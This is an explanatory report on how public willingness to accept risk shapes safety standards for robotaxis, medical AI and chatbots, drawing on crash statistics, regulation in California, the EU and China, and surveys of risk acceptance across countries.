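# How Public Willingness to Accept AI Risk Shapes Deployment Safety Standards

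## Three AI products, their regulators, and the claim to be tested

In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo reports that its cars have had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

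Both statements can be true, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, but they still seem at odds. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" full of deaths. His statement appears in the Colorado Department of Transportation's bulletin *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*.

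AI products reach the public under very different rules. A self-driving car needs a state permit before it can carry the public in California, and many programs that help doctors read scans must first pass review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A chatbot usually needs no permit. Rules for the same product also differ between countries. One explanation is that people tolerate more risk from some technologies than from others, and more in some countries than in others, and officials write the rules accordingly. Risk acceptance usually means the risk people will tolerate in return for a technology's benefits. Researchers infer it from surveys or from the risks people already take.

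### Risk, exposure and deployment

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). Probability and severity can vary independently, so a product rarely has one risk figure. Waymo's robotaxis (taxis with no human driver on board) have had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. For serious injuries, the figures are 0.01 and 0.21. Any single figure for the risk of a robotaxi therefore depends on which harms it counts.

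Risk also depends on exposure, meaning how many people come within reach of a hazard, and for how long or how often. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes this idea from ISO 12100, an international standard for machinery, in which a hot surface or a heavy load becomes dangerous only once a person is near enough to be harmed. For cars, the usual measure of exposure is miles driven. By Waymo's figures, its cars had roughly 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. Ten times the driving at the same rate would bring about 1,800 injury crashes, and the news would report many more of them even though the comparison with human drivers had not changed.

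A crash count means very little without the number of miles driven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles, counting crashes of the kind drivers report to police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) explains that the institute could calculate this rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. For medical AI, the natural unit is the patient or the scan. It is hard to choose a unit for chatbots, because a count of users treats a person who asks one question about train times the same as a person who talks to a chatbot every night for a year.

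Deployment means putting a product into ordinary use, outside a test. The California DMV's rulebook, *Order to Adopt*, defines it for autonomous vehicles as operating one on public roads outside a testing program that the department has authorized. Testing and deployment require different permits, but the distinction matters less to a pedestrian, who meets the same car at the same crossing whether the company is testing it or selling rides in it.

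### Stringency and pace

A safety standard is a requirement that a product must meet before people may use it or continue using it. Standards differ in stringency, meaning how much safety they require and how much proof of it. In aviation, for example, regulators allow a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation for critical functions such as flight control (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*).

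California's April 2026 regulations for self-driving cars mainly require companies to provide evidence that their vehicles are safe. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without one, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A test without an injury crash therefore shows almost nothing about how often a car will hurt someone, and most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. Levy and Perl found that none of the main AI frameworks in the EU, China or the United States puts a number on acceptable risk. They want a public authority to set that number, as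 a value judgment, before engineers test anything. Public risk acceptance would most naturally enter a standard at that step.

Pace is how quickly regulators and companies let products into wider use, and how quickly governments write or revise the rules. Strict rules often slow deployment, but California's recent history shows that pace and stringency can change separately. In November 2025, five months before its new regulations, the DMV let Waymo operate well beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles under the existing rules, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In April 2026, the new regulations increased both stringency and pace. They required more evidence and gave the DMV new powers to restrict a company's fleet, but they also lifted the ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which opened the state to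 driverless freight.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties staggered over the following years. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, now gives 2 August 2026 as the "original" date for most requirements on high-risk systems and for certain transparency duties on chatbots. A postponed requirement can be just as stringent on paper, but it protects nobody until it applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may fix poor rules in place, while those that wait for firm evidence may see the harm come first.

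### Robotaxis, medical AI and chatbots

Governments can control a product by requiring approval before release (*ex ante*) or by correcting harm afterwards through lawsuits, recalls and fines (*ex post*). Most products face some of both, but the balance varies widely.

Robotaxis expose cyclists and road workers to a risk that only the passengers chose. Waymo counts 24 injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists through June 2026, compared with about 200 that human drivers would have had, so on this record people who never chose robotaxis also get a large share of the safety gain. They may still object to a risk that someone else imposes, even when it replaces a larger one. California requires more than one kind of permission before a service can operate. When the DMV widened Waymo's territory, the company still needed the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve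 its service in San Diego. The state then corrects problems through fleet restrictions and orders like the freeway ban. Federal regulators rely mostly on correcting problems after deployment, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports mainly to track defects and enforce recalls.

Medical AI covers software that helps detect disease, read images or choose a treatment. The patient bears the physical risk, but a hospital or physician chooses the tool. A patient who agrees to a scan may not know that software will read it, and most patients could not judge the software if they were told. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) calls AI a "credence good", one whose quality the buyer cannot know before buying, and gives this as the reason the law regulates it at several points. In the United States, the FDA checks safety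 before physicians use a device, and malpractice law assigns fault when a patient is harmed. Stricter review before use can reduce liability afterward. Under earlier FDA rules, approval in Class III, the category for the riskiest devices, could protect a company from some claims by injured patients.

Using a chatbot, a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, is less voluntary than it looks. Chatbots seem the most voluntary of the three products because nobody has to open one, but a customer who wants a refund may find that only a chatbot answers, and a person who takes bad advice from one may pass the consequences on to a child or an employee. Regulators mostly do not require permission before release. Germany's regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, groups customer service chatbots with spam filters and computer games, which face no rules or minimal ones such as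 transparency duties. (The large general-purpose models behind many chatbots carry further obligations under the AI Act.) According to Levy and Perl, the United States had no binding federal AI law as of early 2026. The American and British governments both run institutes that test advanced models, but *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that these institutes cannot attach conditions to a release or order a recall. China is the exception, as its 2023 rules require a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Levy and Perl note that Chinese regulators are chiefly concerned with risks to political discourse, whereas European law starts from the rights of individuals.

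A chatbot can therefore face a pre-release check in China and none in Germany, and the Chinese check targets a different harm. Anyone who ranks countries by how strictly they regulate chatbots has to specify which harm they mean.

Which approach suits AI better is disputed. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reviews the case for regulating AI before release, made by legal scholars including Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski. They argue that rules set in advance let a society shape a design for everyone and prevent harm, while a lawsuit only compensates the people who sue. Scherer adds that AI may be hard to control once it exists, but that this doesn't make its development any harder to direct beforehand.

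*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues the opposite. AI systems adapt, draw on changing data and behave differently in different settings, so some harms will show up only in real use, however careful the review. For chatbots, Levy and Perl cite direct evidence for this view. In the work they cite, leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5 to 20 percent of cases after small changes to a prompt's form that kept its meaning. An examiner who approved such a model on one phrasing of a test would know little about how it responds to another. That is a serious problem for approval by benchmark, but it gives no reason to expect lawsuits to do better.

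*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes prior authorization for some machine-learning systems whose failures would be serious, and ordinary liability law for most software. Its most striking precedent is the airline passenger screening that the United States made compulsory in 1973, after which hijackings fell from dozens a year to almost none. It is a good precedent for hazards that officials already understand, since officials in 1973 knew what hijackers carried on board.

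### The four-link claim

The explanation that runs through public opinion needs four things to be true.

1. Publics differ in the risk they accept, between countries and between products.
2. Those differences reach the people who set safety standards.
3. The standards then differ in stringency or in pace.
4. Deployment under those standards changes both the evidence about safety and what the public thinks.

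Any of these could be false while the others hold. A test of whether publics differ would ask people in several countries the same question about the same product, with the same benefit attached. If the answers were much alike, the explanation would fail at the start. Keeping the benefit the same needs the most care, because people in places with few doctors may welcome medical AI only because they stand to gain more from it, and may be no more willing to accept risk than people elsewhere. It would also count against the link if people who tell pollsters they would never ride in a robotaxi then ride in one.

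The link between public attitudes and regulators' decisions is the easiest to assume and probably the hardest to show. California adopted its 2026 regulations after an extensive period of public comment, but people who comment on vehicle regulations are hardly a representative sample of Californians. Regulators also face other pressures. Levy and Perl report the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's finding that industry lobbying produced broad exemptions in the AI Act. Inherited law is an even stronger alternative explanation. Medical AI is checked before sale because medical devices already were, while chatbots had no such regulator, and this could explain the whole contrast without public attitudes. If inherited law explains everything, rules on chatbots should stay light even where the public is alarmed. If attitudes matter, new rules should appear first where people are most worried.

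The claim that public attitudes shape safety standards would fail if countries with clearly different attitudes required the same evidence and let products spread at the same speed. Almost no AI standard states a number, so researchers have to compare proxies such as test miles, the documents a company must file, or the months between application and approval. The pace of deployment is an unreliable proxy because companies partly set it. For example, Waymo stopped freeway driving in all its American markets, although only California had ordered it to (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

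The last link in the claim is that experience with a product changes both what regulators know and what the public thinks, which brings the argument back to its starting point. The EU AI Act already assumes the first half, since it defines post-market monitoring as providers collecting and reviewing experience from use to find what needs correcting. That half would be wrong if years of use left regulators no better informed, which can happen when the data are poor. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged and judged only 22 percent serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. A newspaper reader could not have known this from the raw total. The second half would be wrong if people who live among robotaxis came to think of them just as people elsewhere do.

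If deployment changes public attitudes, the simplest test of the other links becomes unreliable. Suppose people in a country with permissive rules are relaxed about robotaxis. Their attitude may have led to the rules, or they may have relaxed after ten years of uneventful rides under those rules. Distinguishing these explanations requires surveys from before the rules were introduced.

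## What it means to accept a risk, and how it is measured

Old surveys can answer that question only if they measured risk acceptance, and many polls about AI measure something close to it instead. Pollsters and their readers easily confuse five things: whether people feel comfortable with a product, whether they use it, whether they trust the company that makes it, whether they think it should be legal, and whether they accept a stated level of risk from it.

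Suppose a hospital cleaner's shift ends at two in the morning, after the last bus, and she takes a robotaxi home most nights. She isn't comfortable in it, and she doesn't trust the company, which she suspects would hide a crash if it could. She would still vote against a ban, because some human drivers on the road at that hour are drunk. But when an interviewer asks whether she would accept self-driving cars that kill one person in every 100,000 each year, she says no.

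A person can ride in a self-driving car and say she doesn't trust it without contradicting herself. A pollster would count her as a supporter after asking only about riding, and as an opponent after asking only about trust. The company needs to know whether she rides. A regulator setting a threshold, the point at which a car counts as safe enough, needs to know what death rate she would accept and how much thought she gave the question.

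Real respondents separate these things too, though less sharply. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked 273 South Korean students to imagine riding in a taxi. Some read about a human driver and others about a self-driving taxi, both with the safety record of the average human driver. The students rated their fear, their trust, their acceptance of the trip's risk and their willingness to ride, each from 1 to 10. Acceptance and willingness correlated at 0.41, so either one accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the other. Fear correlated at −0.54 with willingness to ride but only −0.18 with acceptance of the risk. If those links are causal, a campaign that reduced fear could get more people to ride in robotaxis without much change in how much risk they accept. The trust question was about the taxi's driving, so it would have missed the cleaner's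 complaint about the company.

### Risks that people already take

The older way to measure risk acceptance, known as revealed preference, is to infer it from the risks people already run rather than from questionnaires. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, made the best-known attempt in 1969. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each established activity, so national accident records would show what people accept.

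In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report Starr's conclusion that the public will accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that provide the same benefit. Starr also concluded that accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so the public will accept about eight times the risk from an activity that is twice as beneficial.

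A safety threshold for robotaxis is hard to derive from this. If society has already struck the right balance for driving, a robotaxi that offers at least the same benefits is acceptable once it is as safe as a human driver. But a cyclist on the same road did not choose the risk the robotaxi poses. Taken literally, the 1,000-fold gap between acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks would let the cyclist demand a level of safety that no car has ever reached.

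The numbers are also shaky. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data. His cube law came partly from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. When Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour as pay for the work itself, leaving only the part that might compensate for danger, the relationship became close to a straight line. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For involuntary ones it was about the sixth power, but that curve rested on only three points after they removed natural hazards, which had no benefit figure and which Starr had placed arbitrarily on the chart. One of the three was motor vehicles, which many drivers would consider a voluntary risk. Because the two exponents differ so much, no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk can hold at every level of benefit.

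Estimates of accepted risk depend heavily on assumptions. Starr estimated that electricity is worth about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference changes the accepted risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the whole gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Starr had attached caveats to these relationships between risk and benefit, and Otway and Cohen mostly criticized people who quoted the relationships without the caveats.

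A deeper problem is that accident records measure the risks people actually ran, whereas people choose based on the risks they think they are running, and for many reasons besides risk. Americans took up driving as cars became safer, but their disposable incomes also grew about fourfold over the same period, so many of them may have started driving because they could afford a car rather than because they judged it safe enough. Robotaxi ridership is just as ambiguous. The cleaner's nightly trips would be recorded as acceptance, even though the cleaner takes them mostly because the buses stop at midnight.

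### Asking people directly

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they used questionnaires instead, an approach known as stated preference. In 1978 they published a survey of 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies ranging from vaccination to handguns. Some participants rated the activities by risk and others by benefit, giving the lowest a score of 10 and scaling the rest against it. Then everyone judged whether each activity's present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The researchers divided the perceived risk by that factor to get an acceptable level. For example, an activity with a risk score of 50 that ought to be five times safer has an acceptable level of 10.

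In half of their judgments, respondents thought the activity should be safer, and in only 40 percent did they think its risk was about right. This counts against Starr's assumption that society was already near the right balance.

The participants also rated each activity on nine traits, and these ratings fell into two groups that later studies have found repeatedly. The first, dread, combines a gut feeling of horror with lack of control, the chance of many deaths at once, and an unfair split in which some people bear the risk while others benefit. The second, the unknown, covers risks that are new, delayed, or poorly understood by scientists and by the people exposed to them. According to Slovic and colleagues, dread matters most. The more dread a hazard arouses, the more people want its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they want. Experts, by contrast, mostly judge risk by the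 expected number of deaths per year.

A robotaxi has several of these traits. Its passenger has no control over the driving, the technology is new, and a pedestrian can be hurt without gaining anything from the ride. Novelty matters partly because an accident with an unfamiliar technology is also a warning of future accidents. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it restructured the whole industry, an effect nobody could have predicted from the death toll.

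The traits do not always determine whether people accept a risk, though, and a very good safety record can apparently outweigh a good deal of dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants thought people had much less control over the risks of commercial flying than over those of driving, and they dreaded flying more. But they judged that flying would still be acceptable if it were slightly riskier, while motor vehicles needed to be about five to eight times safer.

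Some of the other answers are harder to explain. The same people wanted skiing to be between 7 and 12 times safer and handguns hardly safer at all, although they gave handguns the highest risk score on the list. The two groups had 33 and 42 people, so a few extreme answers could account for this, or some participants may have misunderstood a difficult question. But their ranking of the 30 activities by risk was close to the 1978 ranking. People seem to be fairly consistent about which things are riskier and much less consistent about how much safer each should become. This is a problem for setting thresholds, which depend on the second kind of answer.

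### Four to five times as safe as a human driver

The most quoted figure for self-driving cars comes from Liu, Yang and Xu's *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (*Risk Analysis*, 2019). They surveyed a convenience sample in Tianjin, China, questioning whoever was available and willing in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. After they discarded careless answers, 499 respondents remained, of whom 239 had answered about cars with human drivers and 260 about self-driving cars.

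Everyone first read figures on road deaths and injuries. The self-driving group also saw a description and picture of the technology and was told that such cars would handle everyday transport in the future. Respondents then saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and rated each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The death rates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million.

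Liu and colleagues counted the last two as acceptance and plotted the share of people accepting each death rate against the rate on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line for each type of car, and fewer people accepted any given rate from self-driving cars than from human drivers. By these lines, half of the respondents would accept about 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human drivers and about 0.5 from self-driving cars, a ratio of roughly four. Averaged over acceptance levels from 30 to 80 percent, the ratio was 4.7. The researchers derived "four to five times as safe" from these ratios, and no respondent compared the two kinds of car.

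The researchers also compared these rates with the global road death rate, which the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) gives as 17.4 per 100,000 people a year in *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent*. Self-driving cars would have to cut this rate by a factor of four to five, to between about 3.5 and 4.4. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* rounds this to three to five deaths per 100,000 "drivers", but "drivers" is a mistake because the baseline counts everyone, including people who don't drive.

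That division is based on the assumption that people accept today's death rate from human drivers, but these respondents didn't. Half of them accepted human driving only at 0.21 deaths per 100,000 people, about 80 times below the world rate. Half accepted self-driving cars at 0.05, about 350 times below it. A death rate of 3.5 to 4.4 per 100,000 from self-driving cars would therefore still be 70 to 87 times the rate that half of the sample accepted.

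Liu and colleagues propose two levels in response. They call a risk tolerable when the technology is four to five times as safe, meaning that people will bear the risk for a benefit while expecting further reductions. They call it broadly acceptable, or too small for people to worry much about, after a hundredfold improvement on today's roads, to about the level of trains and airliners. The evidence for the first level is stronger because it comes from comparing two groups who answered the same questions, so a quirk in the questions should affect both alike. The hundredfold figure lacks this protection because it compares respondents' answers with real deaths, and it depends on taking at face value their claim that they reject roads they use every day.

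The two methods of measuring risk acceptance therefore give very different results for ordinary driving. Starr would have concluded that people in Tianjin accept the risk of Chinese roads because they travel on them. When asked, they accepted about a ninetieth of that risk. Neither figure is clearly right, since hardly anyone in a large city can avoid traffic, and hardly anyone has a practised sense of what a risk of two deaths per million means.

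Peng Liu, who led the study, said in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that it was a single survey and "not conclusive". Liu asked for it to be repeated in more countries.

### Repeats and a challenge

In 2020, Liu, Lin Wang and Charles Vincent put the same questions to 549 people in South Korea. The ratio for deaths was 5.5. For injuries it was 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in the Chinese data, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both, so respondents asked for a bigger improvement on human drivers where the harm was worst. These ratios are low enough for a real service to meet. By Waymo's count, excluding freeways, human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its robotaxis, which is above the injury ratio for either country.

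Liu, Wang and Vincent also checked this result by telling 120 Korean students that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver, then comparing their answers with those the earlier students had given about an ordinary taxi. Acceptance of the risk was almost identical, at 4.61 and 4.62 out of 10, though the students were still more afraid of the self-driving taxi. This is decent evidence that five times as safe is enough, but it cannot show that five times is necessary, because no students were told about a taxi that was two or three times as safe.

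One explanation for such high demands is that drivers compare the car with themselves. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed American drivers online and found, as psychologists have for decades, that most consider themselves safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads. Those are three of the five questions that the cleaner answered differently, but most of Nees's respondents set a high bar on all three. If Nees is right, a car that is "safer than the average driver" will disappoint most drivers, because they will assume it is less safe than they are.

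Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested this idea on a much larger sample of 4,566 Americans across three studies. The first two studies used nationally representative samples, and Nees's pattern held in both. Half of the first sample thought that at least 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and people with a higher opinion of their own driving wanted self-driving cars to be safer. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver.

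In the third study, the researchers tried to change that opinion by telling half of the participants that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one example. These participants then rated themselves safer than 61 percent of drivers on average, compared with 73 percent for the other participants. They also became less demanding about human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not detectably change. So Nees's comparison is real, but people's inflated view of their own driving may not be why they demand so much of self-driving cars. A few lines of text on a screen may have been too weak to change those demands. The simpler explanation is that people want more from a machine for reasons unrelated to their own driving, such as the lower trust that Liu, Wang and Vincent found.

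Shariff and colleagues also asked some participants about human drivers. In the third study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 percent. Much of what looks like suspicion of AI is a wish for a better-than-average driver, whether human or AI.

### How far to trust the answers

Small changes of wording can alter what a percentage means. In their first study, Shariff and colleagues asked what share of accidents a self-driving car would have to avoid. They later suspected that many people had answered the more familiar question of what share of drivers the car would have to beat. A car with 75 percent fewer accidents is four times as safe as the average driver, while a car that beats 75 percent of drivers may be only modestly safer, depending on how much drivers vary. In the second study, they asked people to rank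 the car against other drivers, and people still gave high figures. This supports the general pattern, but it doesn't help turn the answers into an accident rate that a regulator could set.

Very small probabilities cause more trouble. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, reports Slovic's example of car travel, in which the chance of dying was about one in 4 million on any one trip but about one in 140 over a lifetime of some 50,000 trips. (Multiplying the risk per trip by 50,000 gives one in 80, but either lifetime figure is far higher than the risk per trip.) A robotaxi survey could correctly state the risk per ride, per year or per lifetime, and would probably get different levels of acceptance. In Tianjin, though, Liu and colleagues tried deaths per population and deaths per distance driven, and the ratio between the two kinds of car was much the same.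 The difficulty grows with rarer and larger harms, such as the catastrophic AI risks that researchers have asked Australians about.

The rates that respondents are shown may also affect their answers. The middle of Liu and colleagues' list of death rates, counting in factors of ten, is one in 100,000, almost exactly the rate at which half of the Koreans accepted human driving. This could be a coincidence, and the Chinese respondents came out lower on the same list. But people who have no feel for a quantity often choose an answer near the middle of the scale they are given. This is another reason to rely on the ratio rather than the levels.

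All of these answers are hypothetical. Shariff and colleagues warn that real behaviour could differ substantially from what people say about the future. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similar gap between words and behaviour in a survey of 1,100 Germans led by Philipp Brauner. Respondents disliked the idea that AI will know everything about them, though Brauner points out that many people freely tell chatbots personal details. For robotaxis, researchers can now ask people who ride in them, but those people have chosen to ride, so the most worried people will be missing.

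The evidence that people accept more risk when they see a benefit is weaker than one would expect. In a 1978 study, acceptable risk was somewhat higher for activities that participants found more beneficial, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such link in 2013. Their study also included something close to an experiment, in which 42 participants began by considering only the benefits of each activity and 33 by considering only the deaths. Across the 30 activities, these two groups did not differ in how much safer they wanted things to be. Those who started with the benefits wanted motor vehicles to be 4.7 times safer, compared with 7.9 times for the others, but one gap among 30 comparisons in groups this small could easily be chance.

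Brauner's survey seems to point the other way. The Germans rated 71 brief descriptions of possible AI developments, and the benefit they perceived in each one predicted their overall opinion of it better than the perceived risk did. Brauner suggests that developers who want acceptance may do better to highlight benefits than to reduce risks. That goes too far, because the survey measured whether people viewed a development as positive or negative, not whether they would accept a stated chance of harm. The researchers also didn't show a benefit to some respondents and withhold it from others, so the result may partly reflect that people who already like an idea tend to see more good in it.

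### What workshops add

A rating also leaves out the reasons for it. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, argue that most surveys record how risky people find an AI application but not what they think the risk is. Someone who rates an AI judge as "very risky" may fear wrongful convictions, bias against a minority, or a court without compassion. More testing could address the first two but not the third. Kieslich and colleagues therefore asked 488 Germans which risks and benefits they saw in AI that gives legal advice or settles disputes, and how they weighed them against each other. A respondent might worry about bias and still welcome cheaper help for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

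Deliberative workshops take this further. Organisers give evidence to a small group, often a few dozen people, who question specialists and argue with one another for hours or days before reaching a view. Workshops in Britain have done this for the standard that self-driving cars should meet. The main advantage of workshops is time. Fischhoff and colleagues told their participants in 1978 that they faced "a difficult, if not impossible, task", and participants in the 2013 repeat spent about 90 minutes on it, alone at a screen. Workshop participants who don't know what one death in 100,000 means can ask, and they can change their answers after hearing from a person who cannot drive.

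Workshops can also bring out objections that a question about risk levels can't capture. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued in 1982, as Slovic and colleagues report, that disputes about risk are often about whether the institutions in charge deserve their authority and whether hazards and benefits are distributed fairly. A person who thinks a city should have had a say before robotaxis arrived may tick "never accept" at every death rate in a survey. That answer looks like an extreme demand for safety, but in a workshop the person can explain that a safer car would not resolve the objection.

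A few dozen people are too few to give a reliable percentage, and the organisers choose which evidence and specialists they hear. Taking part also makes participants less typical of the public. After two days of briefings, their view may be a good guide to what the public would accept if it knew more, but it may not predict well how the public will react the morning after a fatal crash.

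## How risk acceptance differs between countries and products

Evidence on how countries differ comes almost entirely from polls, because comparing countries takes far more people than a workshop can hold, and there is less of it than headlines suggest. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only about one in ten compared countries, more than a quarter dealt with the United States, and ten were about autonomous vehicles. Most international polls measure comfort, trust or willingness to use a product rather than acceptance of a stated risk, so a gap between two countries may not reflect a difference in risk acceptance.

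### Self-driving cars

The widest gap is between China and Europe. XPENG's *Britain’s AI mobility dilemma* (2026) reports that 13 percent of people in six European countries would step into a fully self-driving car today, compared with 70 percent in major Chinese cities. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker that sells in Europe, paid the agency Improof Research for the survey. The agency questioned 5,107 people in Britain, France, Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden, and 1,008 in China, in the first half of May 2026.

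The sponsor has an obvious interest in the subject, but the samples are a bigger problem. The European figures represent whole countries, while the Chinese figures represent only big cities, where people are more likely to have seen a robotaxi. A national Chinese sample would probably still show a gap, though. If only a third of Chinese people felt as these city residents do and the rest felt as Europeans do, about 32 percent of the country would still get in a robotaxi, more than twice the European share.

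Other surveys also find the Chinese more enthusiastic. BCG, a consultancy, found that 61 percent of Chinese consumers and 45 percent of Brazilians would ride in a fully autonomous taxi, against roughly 30 to 34 percent in more reluctant markets. The two Chinese figures are fairly close, but estimates for the reluctant countries range from an eighth to a third. In 2020, when few people anywhere had ridden in a driverless car, Continental's *The benefits of autonomous driving are increasingly being seen* reported that most people in China and Japan welcomed the technology, while 75 percent of Americans found it scary. Continental makes car parts, so it too had a commercial interest in the technology.

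Within Europe, Britain seems especially wary of self-driving cars. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, Britons were the most wary of the eight publics, and 73 percent felt uneasy about driverless cars. According to Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, Britons fear job losses most. Safer cars would not ease that worry, so some of the unease has little to do with how much risk people accept. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* also suggests that some unease is not about safety. Most Londoners felt uncomfortable about the cars, yet they tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

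The British figure also varies widely with the question asked. When YouGov polled 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis, 59 percent said they would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances, 79 percent trusted them little or not at all, and 85 percent would pick a human driver at the same price and convenience. That 26-point range is nearly as large as the gap between China and the reluctant countries in BCG's survey. Britain did not stand out in an older YouGov survey of 18 markets, which asked who was looking forward to buying an autonomous car. The share was 17 percent in Britain and France, 18 percent in Germany and 19 percent in the United States.

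Journalists sometimes miss these distinctions. XPENG found that 63 percent of Spaniards trusted "AI in cars", compared with 34 percent of Britons and 32 percent of Swedes. Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* gave the Spanish and British figures as the shares who would travel in an autonomous car. They cannot be, because they would put the six-country average above 13 percent even if nobody in the other four countries said yes. People who trust AI in cars may be thinking of adaptive cruise control, one of the driver aids that 42 to 53 percent of Europeans are comfortable with.

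Most of these polls ask about passengers, although robotaxis also put other road users at risk. But Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019) asked 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries about both riding in autonomous vehicles and driving alongside them.

### Medical AI

For medical AI, the broadest evidence comes from hospital patients. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. About half came from radiology departments. Staff gave questionnaires to willing patients in the hospitals, so the survey missed people who avoid hospitals or cannot reach one.

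Overall, 58 percent of patients viewed the use of AI in medicine positively and 10 percent negatively. The positive share was 63 percent in North America, 62 percent in Asia, 55 percent in Europe, 53 percent in South America, 51 percent in Africa and 48 percent in Australia. That 15-point range is much smaller than the 57-point gap between China and Europe in XPENG's survey, although continental averages hide differences between countries.

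Asian patients viewed medical AI more favorably than European patients in general, but they were more cautious about it where a mistake could kill. Busch and colleagues asked how serious an illness could be before patients would no longer want AI used. In Europe, 37 percent would allow it even for severe cases such as cancer, compared with 28 percent in Asia, where more patients would limit it to minor illnesses such as colds. A regulator who used the question about general attitudes to measure risk acceptance would have ranked the two continents in the wrong order.

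Another question was about which errors patients would tolerate from diagnostic software, a choice that anyone setting a standard for it has to make. About 46 percent of patients preferred an AI that misses almost nothing but often gives false alarms. Another 36 percent preferred one that rarely gives false alarms but sometimes misses a disease, and the rest wanted the two errors to be about equally common. Australians favoured avoiding missed diagnoses by 58 percent to 28, while Asian patients split almost evenly, 40 to 39. If these samples resemble the wider public, software tuned to avoid missed diagnoses would suit Australian patients better than Asian ones.

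Patients in different regions largely agreed that physicians should be in charge. When Busch and colleagues asked them to suppose that AI and physicians were equally accurate, 73 percent wanted the two to work together with the physician making the final decision, and 4 percent wanted AI to diagnose alone. The share who wanted the physician to decide ranged only from 67 percent in Asia to 80 percent in Australia. Because the question assumed equal accuracy, an expectation of fewer errors cannot explain the preference for physicians. Patients may want someone who can explain the decision or be held responsible for it.

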